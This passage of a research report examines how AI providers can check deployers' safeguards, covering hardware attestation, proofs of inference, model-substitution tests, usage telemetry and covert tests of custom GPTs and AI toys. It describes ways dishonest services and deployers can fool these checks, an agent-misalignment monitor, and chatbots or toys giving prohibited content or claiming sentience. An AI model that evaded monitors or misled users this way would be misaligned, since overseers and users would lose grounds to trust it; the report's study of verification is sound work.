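3. In use, another TEE checks that the loaded model has the same hash as the audited one. Each answer that users receive comes with an attestation linking it to the model and its score.

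Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, summarisation and toxic prompts, with 500 prompts in each test. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors and a graphics processor (GPU). The first three set-ups below ran a compressed model, and the GPU ran a more precise version. Prices are per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates.

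| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary server, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary server, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary server with the same number of cores, and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's abstract gives the GPU comparison as 21.7 times, but by the paper's own prices that is the ratio between an ordinary four-core server and the GPU.

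At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would need about 15 hours to run a test of 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. That is acceptable for a test that an auditor runs once for each new version of a filter, but far too slow for a chatbot, whose users would get little more than a word per second.

Most of the extra cost comes from running the model without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves did not support. Newer GPUs, beginning with NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode and can work with a TEE on the main processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on such hardware to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU use. They also noted that the protected mode did not yet work across several GPUs, which ruled out models too large for one GPU.

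In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system for this newer hardware, combining an H100 with Intel's TDX, a TEE that can hold a complete virtual machine. With Llama-3.1-8B, attestation raised the running time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds for a single prompt and from 227 to 256 seconds for a session of 50 prompts. Both increases were about 29 seconds because nearly all the added time went into hashing, mainly of the 15-gigabyte model. Attesting a whole session therefore adds far less time per answer than attesting each answer separately. However, the baseline already ran in protected mode, so these figures exclude any time the protection itself adds.

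This approach could close the gap in Proof-of-Guardrail by running the filter model on a protected GPU instead of at an outside service. PAL\*M can also attest that a model was fine-tuned from another on a particular dataset. A deployer that adapted a standard filter to its own field could use this to prove where the adapted version came from.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. The company that runs the model first publishes a commitment to its weights. It can then prove that those weights produced a given output without revealing the weights. Unlike an attestation, the proof holds no matter who owns the computer.

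In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that proofs of inference would let users detect a routing service that had secretly substituted another model, or an attacker who had tampered with the output. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is more specific, putting the proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary deployment on eight H100s needs to process the prompt.

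Song also points out that FlashProve proves the output of a stand-in model that calculates with whole numbers, while commercial systems use faster, less exact arithmetic. Their outputs can differ on long texts or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest company may then be unable to prove that its model gave the answer it did.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), published systems need between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds of proof time per token. At those rates, a proof for a 500-token message would take between ten seconds and seven and a half minutes.

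Proofs are getting faster, though. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 on a model with 32 billion parameters. Part of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and Sable is not zero-knowledge, so it does not hide the weights. This matters less for an open-source filter, whose weights are public. If Sable's rate carried over to a filter the size of Llama Guard, a proof for a 500-token message would take two to three seconds.

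Some designs save time by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a model's entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. In exchange, the faster method relies on an assumption about how distinguishable models are, rather than on standard cryptographic assumptions.

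Song's system checks a random sample of the computation and by default tolerates errors in just under half of the total computation. That is enough to catch a company that routes a request to a cheaper model, because almost all of the computation is then wrong. Lowering the tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof require about 6.6 times as much computation. Even with the default tolerance, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

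No major vendor seems to sell such proofs yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, found no such product at the four vendors it examined and rated the technique as still needing research and development. FlashProve appeared two months later, but its overhead remains too high for routine use with large models.

Proofs that took less computation would still cover only part of what a provider needs to know about a deployer. A proof that Claude wrote an answer doesn't show that a separate filter inspected it. Song's first version explicitly leaves out external classifiers, which would need their own commitments and proofs. A deployer that proved its filter had returned "unsafe" would still have to show that its software then blocked the text. An attested wrapper covers that step because it includes the ordinary program code around the model.

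### Detecting a substituted model from its text

A user of Proof-of-Guardrail who doubts that an outside service runs the model it advertises could also look for signs of a different model in the text the service returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest service can make this difficult. The service can recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model, or it can use a cheaper model for only some requests.

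*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) proposes a test for the mixed case. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and scores how unlikely that copy is to produce each answer the service returns. Honest services use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for a common shift. It then flags the service if more answers remain highly unlikely than legitimate settings would explain.

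With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 settings, it caught simulated services that answered 10% of requests with a cheaper or older model at least 69% of the time. One audit cost less than $0.16 in access fees and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

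The auditor needs the model's weights, so an outsider can test a service that offers Llama but not one that offers Claude. Anthropic could run the test for its own models. It might also use the test to look for products that run on Claude without its knowledge, although a deployer's instructions and edits would probably make the text harder to recognise.

The method is poorly suited to checking filters. A filter that lets an answer through leaves its text unchanged, so there is nothing unusual to detect. Testing the filter model directly is also hard, because a model like Llama Guard returns only a short verdict, which provides little data for a statistical test.

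### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation is strong evidence that a filter was present for one answer, but no evidence that the filter is effective, as Llama Guard's misses show.

A dishonest deployer can make this worse by studying the filter's code, which has to be public for users to verify it, and finding wording that gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives its readers false advice while presenting valid proofs. They recommend that users demand proofs only for filters that experts consider best practice, since few users will judge a filter themselves. A provider could make this choice for users by publishing a list of approved filters and their hashes. Microsoft's requirement for "strong" controls, for instance, would be much easier to check if Microsoft named the filters that qualify.

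An attestation covers only the answer it comes with, so a deployer could attest that the filter ran on its website and leave its mobile app unfiltered. The app's users would receive no attestations, but most would not know to expect any.

A provider could make such a second route harder to set up by giving the deployer's access key only to a program that has proved its identity by attestation. *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a similar principle for AI on customers' machines, which is to verify the environment before releasing credentials or models to it. With the key restricted this way, the model's raw answers would go to the wrapper, and the deployer could not use the same key on an unfiltered server. The deployer could still open another account or use another provider's model for the app.

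The same idea could protect weights that a provider shares with selected customers. The company OPAQUE has published a standard for tying model weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). The idea would not work for weights that anyone can download, because the provider has nothing left to withhold.

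Users also need to know that they are connected to the machine that produced the attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a protocol meant to guarantee this verifies the software but not the server's location. This gap could let someone divert a user's connection to a compromised machine.

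Attestation cannot verify human review. A TEE can record that someone clicked "approve" and when, but not whether that person read anything. Attestation can do slightly more for disclosure. The wrapper could add a sentence to each answer saying that it comes from an AI, and the commitment would cover that sentence. But the deployer's website or app runs outside the TEE and could remove the sentence before displaying the answer. Users who checked the commitment would notice the change, but they would already know they were dealing with software and wouldn't need the disclosure.

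Attestation is therefore useful mainly for filters that deployers run themselves, since a provider can look up the settings of its own.

### Who must hold the hardware

In the Proof-of-Guardrail prototype, AWS owns the server, measures the program and signs the attestation. Jin and colleagues argue that this adds no new party to trust, because the deployer already relies on AWS to run its product. But the user has to trust AWS too. This works because the deployer rents the machine and can't open it.

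Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can forge attestations. Intel treats such attacks as out of scope for its technology, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude them from their security analysis. Schnabl and colleagues say their design withstands physical attackers because the TEE encrypts its memory, but this now looks too optimistic for at least some hardware.

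An attestation from a server in the deployer's own building is therefore weak evidence against that deployer. A verifier may not notice the problem, because a signature that traces back to Intel shows that the processor is genuine but not where it is. She needs separate evidence that a company independent of the deployer controls the machine. AWS's signature on a Nitro attestation provides this, since AWS operates those servers.

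The company that holds the hardware must also have no stake in the result. If Amazon offered its own chatbot on AWS, an attestation signed by AWS would come from the company under inspection. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' platforms, so that each user can choose which one to trust. However, a flaw in any one platform could expose the secret model or test questions.

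A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could move its filter to a cloud company's trusted execution environment (TEE), but it would have to route every answer through that filter. If it keeps everything on site, it would need a mathematical proof instead, and existing systems prove what a model computed but not what the deployer's software did with the result.

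## What providers can learn from their own usage records

Attestation depends on the deployer's cooperation, but a provider that runs its model on its own servers gets some evidence from every request: the account that sent it, the time, the input text and the output text. These data, called *telemetry*, cost little to collect and cover every product that connects directly to the provider. But they don't show what happens outside the provider's servers, and some deployers have contracts that prevent the provider from keeping them.

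### From classifiers to human investigators

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous. A prompt often includes a *system prompt*, the deployer's standing instructions to the model. If the system prompt begins "You help recruiters shortlist candidates", the provider can tell roughly what the product does, even if the deployer never registered it.

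When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it began sorting requests to the model by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It also currently blocks individual users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI developed these checks to keep people from obtaining hazardous information, so a hiring tool without human review would not trigger them.

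One deployer's account may carry requests from a million people, so OpenAI lets deployers attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a string that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI advises deployers to hash the user's email address or username, so that OpenAI can recognise a repeat offender without learning who they are. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, after suspicious activity the whole organisation may lose access if it sends no identifiers, but if it sends them, only the user concerned may lose access. OpenAI doesn't require identifiers, but this gives deployers a good reason to use them.

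Identifiers could also help a provider work out which rules apply. A chatbot that sends 40,000 different identifiers in a week probably serves the public and so must disclose that it is an AI, whereas one that sends twelve may be an internal tool. But the deployer creates the identifiers and can send the same one for every user.

People investigate some of what the classifiers flag. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers who can read stored conversations only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Google Cloud may ask the customer to explain flagged prompts. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may ask customers about their compliance with its policies and may suspend those that don't answer. When a provider suspects that nobody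 reviews a product's recommendations, the best use of telemetry is probably to prompt a question like these to the customer. The reply is only a self-certification, but the provider can then request records.

Providers can also study their traffic without reading individual conversations. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which it described in *Clio* (2024). As *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on the system's privacy, explains, Clio works in four main steps:

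1. An AI model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It summarises each cluster and discards those with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

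A provider that ran such a system on its deployers' traffic might learn that 2% of conversations involve ranking job applicants, which would help it decide how many hiring tools to audit. But the summaries describe conversations rather than companies, so the provider would have to trace a cluster back to particular accounts before auditing anyone. The third step would also hide unusual products with few users.

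### What each safeguard leaves in the data

Providers can sometimes tell from usage records that an AI disclosure is missing, but they can rarely confirm that one is present. Even if a system prompt tells the model to start every chat with "I am an AI assistant", the deployer's app may delete the sentence. A deployer whose system prompt doesn't mention disclosure may instead use an AI label in its interface.

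A system prompt that tells the model to call itself Emma and deny being software is much stronger evidence. The provider can search for such instructions automatically and check how the model answers users who ask whether Emma is a real person. Someone should still look at the product itself before closing the account, because a role-playing game could use the same prompt, and Anthropic allows personas in clearly disclosed fiction.

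A provider has good records of content filtering only for its own tools. OpenAI offers deployers a free service, the Moderation API, that checks text for harmful content. If a chatbot generates 100,000 answers a day and its deployer submits 60,000 texts for moderation, one at a time, then at least 40,000 answers have not gone through that service. If the deployer submits all 100,000, OpenAI still can't tell whether the chatbot blocks the ones the service flags. A deployer that submits none may have a different filter, since OpenAI's *Safety best practices* allows developers to build their own. OpenAI also doesn't keep the content of moderation calls, so an investigator couldn't later see which texts the deployer had checked.

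When a deployer filters users' messages on its own servers, the provider can at least compare the requests it receives with those from similar products. Suppose the provider's classifier flags one request in 5,000 from most homework apps but one in 200 from a particular app. Either that app's input filter is weak or its users are unusual, and both are reasons for a closer look. This comparison doesn't work for filters on the model's answers, because the provider has only the unfiltered answers.

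Human review happens after the output leaves the provider, so the provider has to look for signs that a review was impossible, such as a volume of output too large for the deployer's staff to check. If a product makes 6,000 recommendations per working day and a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 200 hours a day, which is full-time work for 25 people. The provider could ask the deployer who these reviewers are.

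When the product is an agent, a model that acts through software tools, timing is another sign of whether a person reviews its decisions. The agent might rank an applicant last and then call a tool that sends a rejection email. The deployer's software normally reports the result to the model in the next request. If that report arrives half a second after the tool call, nobody reviewed the ranking before the email was sent, unless "sent" means that the email is queued for a recruiter's approval. A deployer that knew about this test could also add a delay. Both signs would therefore catch careless deployers more often than dishonest ones.

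OpenAI already monitors some agents' actions for a related purpose. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it takes a consequential action, such as transferring sensitive data. The system can stop some conversations, but only after a delay, so the action may already be complete. It doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's main interfaces. OpenAI tells deployers to keep human approval for consequential actions, but only the deployers' own records can show whether they do.

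### Published enforcement figures

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. The company doesn't explain the increase, which could reflect better detection, more users or people opening accounts in bulk.

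The figure counts banned accounts, not deployers. A spammer with 1,000 banned free accounts adds 1,000 to the total, while a company whose hiring software rejects a million applicants without review adds one, and only if Anthropic detects it. Like the earlier total, the figure doesn't show whether any bans were for a missing safeguard.

Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but the error rate for all bans could be higher or lower, because people who opened accounts to send spam may not bother to appeal, and some customers with a good case may have moved to another provider.

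Anthropic also made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In 12,614 of them, an automated comparison had matched a file to known abuse material. Telemetry works well for this kind of violation because the file is the evidence. When a deployer may have skipped a review, it would be more informative for the provider to report how many deployers it had asked for review records and how many could produce them.

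### Contracts that keep content out of the logs

Some business customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI has to approve each of these customers, who then become responsible for their users' compliance with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still runs classifiers on each request as it passes through. But if a journalist later reports that a customer's chatbot claimed to be human, OpenAI can't look up the system prompt the chatbot had at the time.

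These exemptions may be especially common in Europe. OpenAI customers that want their data stored there must have zero retention or one of three other arrangements, under which OpenAI keeps less content than usual or restricts its staff from reading it. OpenAI may therefore have the least evidence about some of the deployers subject to the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

Microsoft lets some customers of its Azure cloud apply for *modified abuse monitoring* if they can't or don't want to let it store their prompts for human review. It warns that detection may be less accurate without that review. Microsoft says only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply, and that some advanced models may have stricter conditions. Customers with an account team are usually large, so even a few exemptions could affect many end users.

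Anthropic has moved towards keeping more usage records. Since June 2026, it has required at least 30 days' retention by default for its most capable models. *Covered Models* lists these models, which include Claude Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic says it made the change because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one works.

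Two months later, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The system looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's servers or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule, but Anthropic soon announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

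Anthropic's new system sends alerts directly to the customer without requiring anyone at Anthropic to review them. This makes sense for stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim, but it would make less sense for a missing safeguard, because the alert would go to the company that left it out. The system looks for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than for missing reviews or notices.

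### Models sold through clouds and resellers

A deployer can also get Claude from a cloud company, and what Anthropic can see then depends on the cloud and the model:

| Where the deployer gets Claude | Older models, such as Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Depends on the contract; eligible customers can have zero retention | Anthropic keeps content for at least 30 days by default |
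| Amazon Bedrock | Neither AWS nor Anthropic keeps content | AWS keeps content for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with Anthropic |
| Google Cloud | Logging is off by default | Google keeps content for up to 30 days and may have to share it with Anthropic |

Amazon changed its rules on sharing customer data with Anthropic during 2026. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where people could review them. Under the current rules, described in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does the human review Anthropic requires and sends Anthropic no content. Anthropic therefore has to rely on AWS to notice violations of its usage policy.

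What Google can log on its cloud depends on the customer's contract as well as the model. Google can log prompts to most of its own Gemini models when a classifier finds something suspicious, but customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt by default. For the most capable Claude and OpenAI models, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses unless the project has an exemption. Google also tells customers they must agree to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, whereas Anthropic tells them the data stay in Google's cloud.

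Cloud companies still keep some usage records under zero retention. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that OpenAI must approve each exempt project that uses its main models there, and that Google still records how much text the project processes and how quickly. If cloud companies gave providers just a list of customers and their volumes, providers could draw random samples for audits without seeing any content. Such business records can also support an investigation, as they did when Microsoft examined an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud.

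Some companies use a model through a reseller, which sits between them and the provider. OpenRouter, for example, passes on a hashed identity when a provider requires one. It advises developers to send an identifier for each of their users, and if they don't, all of a developer's requests share a single identity. The provider can use the hash to recognise repeated abuse from the same source, but not to identify the company or what it sells.

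Unauthorised resale is even harder to trace. Anthropic bans services that route other people's requests through ordinary consumer subscriptions, and traffic from such a service may look like one very busy person chatting with Claude. A provider may also know which product to look for and still fail to find its traffic, as happened to OpenAI with one toymaker.

### The privacy case against closer monitoring

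Collecting more usage data would close some of these gaps, but many deployers have good reasons to object. Anthropic discussed its storage rule with more than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals and law firms, and describes their concerns in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Some customers handle legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. A company that lets another business store its data may also have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts.

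End users have even less say. A job applicant has usually not agreed to let an AI company keep her CV for a month to check on the maker of the recruiting software. A stored copy can leak, and governments can demand it. Summaries reduce these risks but don't remove them. *Clio* acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages of the process, especially if the stages fail in the same cases, and that a summary could expose sensitive facts about a whole community. The later *CLIOPATRA* paper describes an attack that extracts private information from this kind of summary.

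Anthropic's argument for retaining conversations is strongest for detecting attacks spread over many requests and accounts, and much weaker for checking required safeguards. A month of stored conversations would still not show whether a recruiter had read the CVs, so storing them would reduce privacy for little benefit. To look for hidden chatbots, a provider could delete the conversations and store only the system prompts, which usually contain no end user's data. The provider's servers already process these prompts with each request, though deployers might still object to storing them because they are trade secrets.

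### Safeguards that providers can run themselves

If the provider runs a safeguard itself, nobody needs to check whether the deployer does. Content filters are the easiest safeguard to move from the deployer to the provider. Microsoft filters prompts and responses on Azure in real time. All customers can adjust the filter thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, so Microsoft can look up which products run without them.

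Filtering on the provider's side also answers much of the privacy objection, because a filter can inspect a request and then discard it. It covers every request that comes through the provider's service, including those from a mobile app that the deployer forgot to connect to its own filter. The provider can also measure thoroughly how well one filter works instead of testing thousands.

The main drawback for deployers is that the provider knows less about their work. AWS points out in a post for public-sector customers that built-in safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate need. They may block a police analyst studying threats or a clinic summarising notes from a crisis call. OpenAI acknowledges that its cybersecurity safeguards sometimes flag legitimate research, and customers with zero retention may get an error in the middle of an answer.

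Providers offer exceptions, but small deployers may not qualify. A charity that runs a crisis line can adjust Azure's filter thresholds like any other customer, but it can't apply to turn a filter off unless it has an account team or an eligible programme.

A general filter also can't replace one designed for a specific product. A reading app for children should block some text that is fine for adults, and a bank may want to block personal investment advice that a licensed adviser could give. The provider could apply such rules for the deployer. It would then only have to check whether the deployer had chosen suitable rules, which is much easier than checking whether a filter it can't see works. However, the deployer could still send some traffic to another provider.

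Providers can only partly take over disclosure from deployers. A provider could add a notice to the first answer in each chat, but the deployer's app could remove it. The notice would also get in the way outside chat, for example when a model drafts an email for a user to edit or fills in a database. And it wouldn't reach a rejected job applicant who receives only the employer's letter.

Human review would be the hardest measure for providers to take over. A provider could hold back each recommendation until someone at the deployer approved it on the provider's website. Like an attested click, this approval would not show that anyone had read the recommendation, and the provider would still have to recognise which outputs are high-risk recommendations. If the provider instead hired its own doctors, lawyers and recruiters to review the recommendations, deployers would have to send them the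 patient's or applicant's full file, which many deployers want to keep from providers.

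## Outside tests of finished products and public notices

People outside the provider and deployer can buy a product and use it, even without access to the provider's records or the deployer's servers. In a *covert test*, the tester poses as an ordinary customer or user so that the deployer has no reason to treat her differently. Researchers and consumer groups have tested chatbots and talking toys this way. Others have looked for the public notices that New York City requires when employers use software to help decide whom to hire.

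### Custom GPTs

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, such as tutoring or debugging code. The builder writes instructions and can add documents or connections to outside services, but doesn't change the underlying model. OpenAI reviews custom GPTs with automated and manual checks before they appear in its GPT Store. Visitors to the store can read a custom GPT's name and description but not its instructions.

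Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested whether these chatbots followed three of OpenAI's rules. The rules prohibited chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship, compromising other people's privacy, and academic dishonesty. The test had four steps:

1. A program searched the store for keywords such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and collected 821 chatbots in about 25 minutes.
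2. OpenAI's model GPT-4o read each chatbot's title and description and wrote five direct requests that might lead it to break the relevant rule. One example asked how to build a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent.
3. The program sent the requests through the ordinary ChatGPT website and recorded the answers.
4. GPT-4o judged each answer against a more detailed version of the rule. A single violation was enough to fail the chatbot.

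The researchers completed the test for 782 chatbots, and 459 (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic chatbots and 7.4% for cybersecurity chatbots.

The 58.7% depends on which keywords the researchers searched for, so it is not an estimate for the whole store, which had more than three million chatbots in 2024. A search for "girlfriend" finds chatbots whose stated purpose already breaks the rule. The cybersecurity keywords included "code" and "coding", which also bring up ordinary programming assistants.

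The test was also strict, because a chatbot failed if any of its five answers broke a rule. If each answer had a 16% chance of breaking a rule, about 58% of chatbots would fail. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a chatbot can produce prohibited content, but it doesn't measure how often users see it. For romantic chatbots, the test's rule was also broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI prohibited chatbots *dedicated* to romantic companionship, whereas the test could fail a chatbot with another purpose for one romantic role-play.

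The researchers checked the AI judge against 40 answers that one person had labelled by hand, and it matched 39 of the labels, an accuracy of 97.5%. Even a few mistakes matter, because one bad answer fails a chatbot. If the judge wrongly marked 2.5% of acceptable answers as bad, it would fail 12% of the chatbots that had answered all five requests properly. The actual share must have been lower in the cybersecurity group, where only 7.4% of chatbots failed for any reason.

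The judge also had an easier task than some testers will face. The researchers had prepared deceptive requests, which hide the same question in a story or role-play, but left them out of the main test. Three of the researchers had labelled a sample of answers, and for deceptive requests they agreed little more often than chance. Rodriguez and colleagues say that extending the method to medical, financial or legal chatbots, the areas where providers most often require human review, would need experts in those fields.

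Testing this way is cheap. The model fees came to $10.06, or about 1.3 cents per chatbot, while the researchers estimate that five minutes of human review would cost about $1.25 in wages. Time was a greater constraint than money because ChatGPT limited paying users to 50 messages every three hours. At that rate, one account would need almost ten days to send five requests to each of 782 chatbots. OpenAI could run the same test without that limit.

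The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI, which replied five days later and asked them to report each chatbot separately through a public form. Over the next two weeks, seven of the reported chatbots disappeared from the store. In *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) had earlier collected data on 786,036 apps in six stores, including the GPT Store. They thought that only 132 of the 5,462 apps that disappeared over five months had probably been removed for policy violations.

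### Whether the model or the deployer caused a failure

A custom GPT can break a rule because of its builder's instructions or because the underlying model would have given the same answer anyway. To separate these causes, Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to ChatGPT without any customisation and got usable results for 688 of the 782 sets. These are the results for the model GPT-4:

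| | ChatGPT broke the rule | ChatGPT complied |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT complied | 14 | 292 |

The custom GPT and ChatGPT had the same result in 93% of cases. Of the 382 custom GPTs that failed, 348 failed on requests that ChatGPT also failed, so their builders may have done nothing to cause the problem. In the other 34 cases, the customisation may have caused the failure. But some of these differences are probably due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same request.

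The table also shows that customisation rarely prevented a failure. Of the 362 sets of requests that ChatGPT failed, the custom GPT handled only 14 acceptably. If many builders had written effective safety instructions, this number should have been much higher.

Some builders clearly caused the violations. Several romantic chatbots consistently adopted the role of a partner or included links to outside services advertising similar chatbots, which ChatGPT did not do when given comparable requests. A tester who could read a chatbot's instructions could often tell whether its builder caused a violation, but builders usually keep those instructions private. Hou and colleagues obtained instructions for only about 7% of the apps they collected.

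Whether a deployer is responsible for a failure inherited from the model depends on what the provider requires. A company that connects its own app to a provider's API can install a separate filter between the model and the user, while the builder of a custom GPT can tell the model to refuse certain requests but can't add such a filter. If the provider requires controls on outputs, as Microsoft does, harmful text that reaches a user shows that those controls were missing or failed in that case, even if the model alone would have given the same answer.

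### Tests of AI toys

Toymakers are deployers of this second kind, and they have an obvious reason to filter what their products say. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys every year before the holidays. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the group bought four toys that use AI chatbots to hold conversations. One couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to test. The others were Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy; Miko 3, a small robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio and unrelated to the AI model of the same name.

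Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid questions about sex, drugs and violence or to suggest asking an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. The researchers then tried conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. Kumma, running on GPT-4o, discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced topics the researchers had not mentioned. Curio's toy kept to its limits. Miko 3 remembered little or nothing the user had said earlier, so it had little opportunity to drift towards unsuitable topics.

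Kumma could easily have passed a test for sexual content that used five separate requests, like the test on custom GPTs. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Kumma's handling of dangerous objects was easier to test, because the bear told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches when they asked.

The testers were adults who raised sexual topics themselves, sometimes persistently. Murray and colleagues accept that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions. The conversations therefore show that Kumma's safeguards could fail badly, but they don't show how many children have heard such answers.

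PIRG published further tests in December. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children aged three and over, also discussed sexual practices. The bunny took about twenty minutes to reach such topics, compared with ten for Kumma. Another toy, Miko 3, claimed to be "alive" and "sentient" when asked. This is troubling in a product for young children, but it doesn't prove that a required notice was missing, because a notice that the toy used AI might have been on the box or in the parents' app.

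The owner of the toy bear Kumma can choose between several AI models, which can make it difficult to identify the cause of a failure. The detailed sexual conversations took place when the bear was running GPT-4o, the default. It gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match when it was running a model from the French company Mistral. To compare the models fairly, a tester would have to hold the same conversations with each one, inside and outside the toy.

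FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. If that system was running during the November tests, it let through unsuitable answers from both models. This would be FoloToy's failure as well as the models', because OpenAI lets companies use their own filters but still requires them to keep minors safe.

### How often toys give unsuitable answers

Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its researchers used accounts set to ages 6 to 13, asked prepared questions and also let testers talk to the toys freely. The researchers rated 27% of the answers unsuitable for children because of content such as self-harm, drugs, risky advice or unsafe role-play.

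In a separate survey by Common Sense Media, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. The organisation believes the true rate is much higher, based on its tests. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 27% from its tests is a share of answers and the 4% is a share of parents. If 27% of answers in ordinary play were unsuitable, nearly every toy would give at least one unsuitable answer in its first twenty.

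Parents may not hear most conversations, and a third of those surveyed were unsure whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate. The prepared questions were also probably harder than those a typical child would ask. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by reporting results for the prepared questions and the free play separately. Toymakers could go further by having independent reviewers rate a random sample of real conversations, but parents would have good reason to object.

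### Two toymakers and OpenAI's records

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's November report, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. OpenAI had told PIRG that it monitored its services for violations, but it acted only after PIRG had bought the bear and published conversations with it. FoloToy also stopped selling all its products during what it called a company-wide safety audit.

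Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught* that FoloToy resumed sales of its Kumma teddy bear after a week of internal review. By December, Kumma was apparently running on OpenAI's newer GPT-5 models. In March 2026, PIRG found that FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said FoloToy's access remained revoked.

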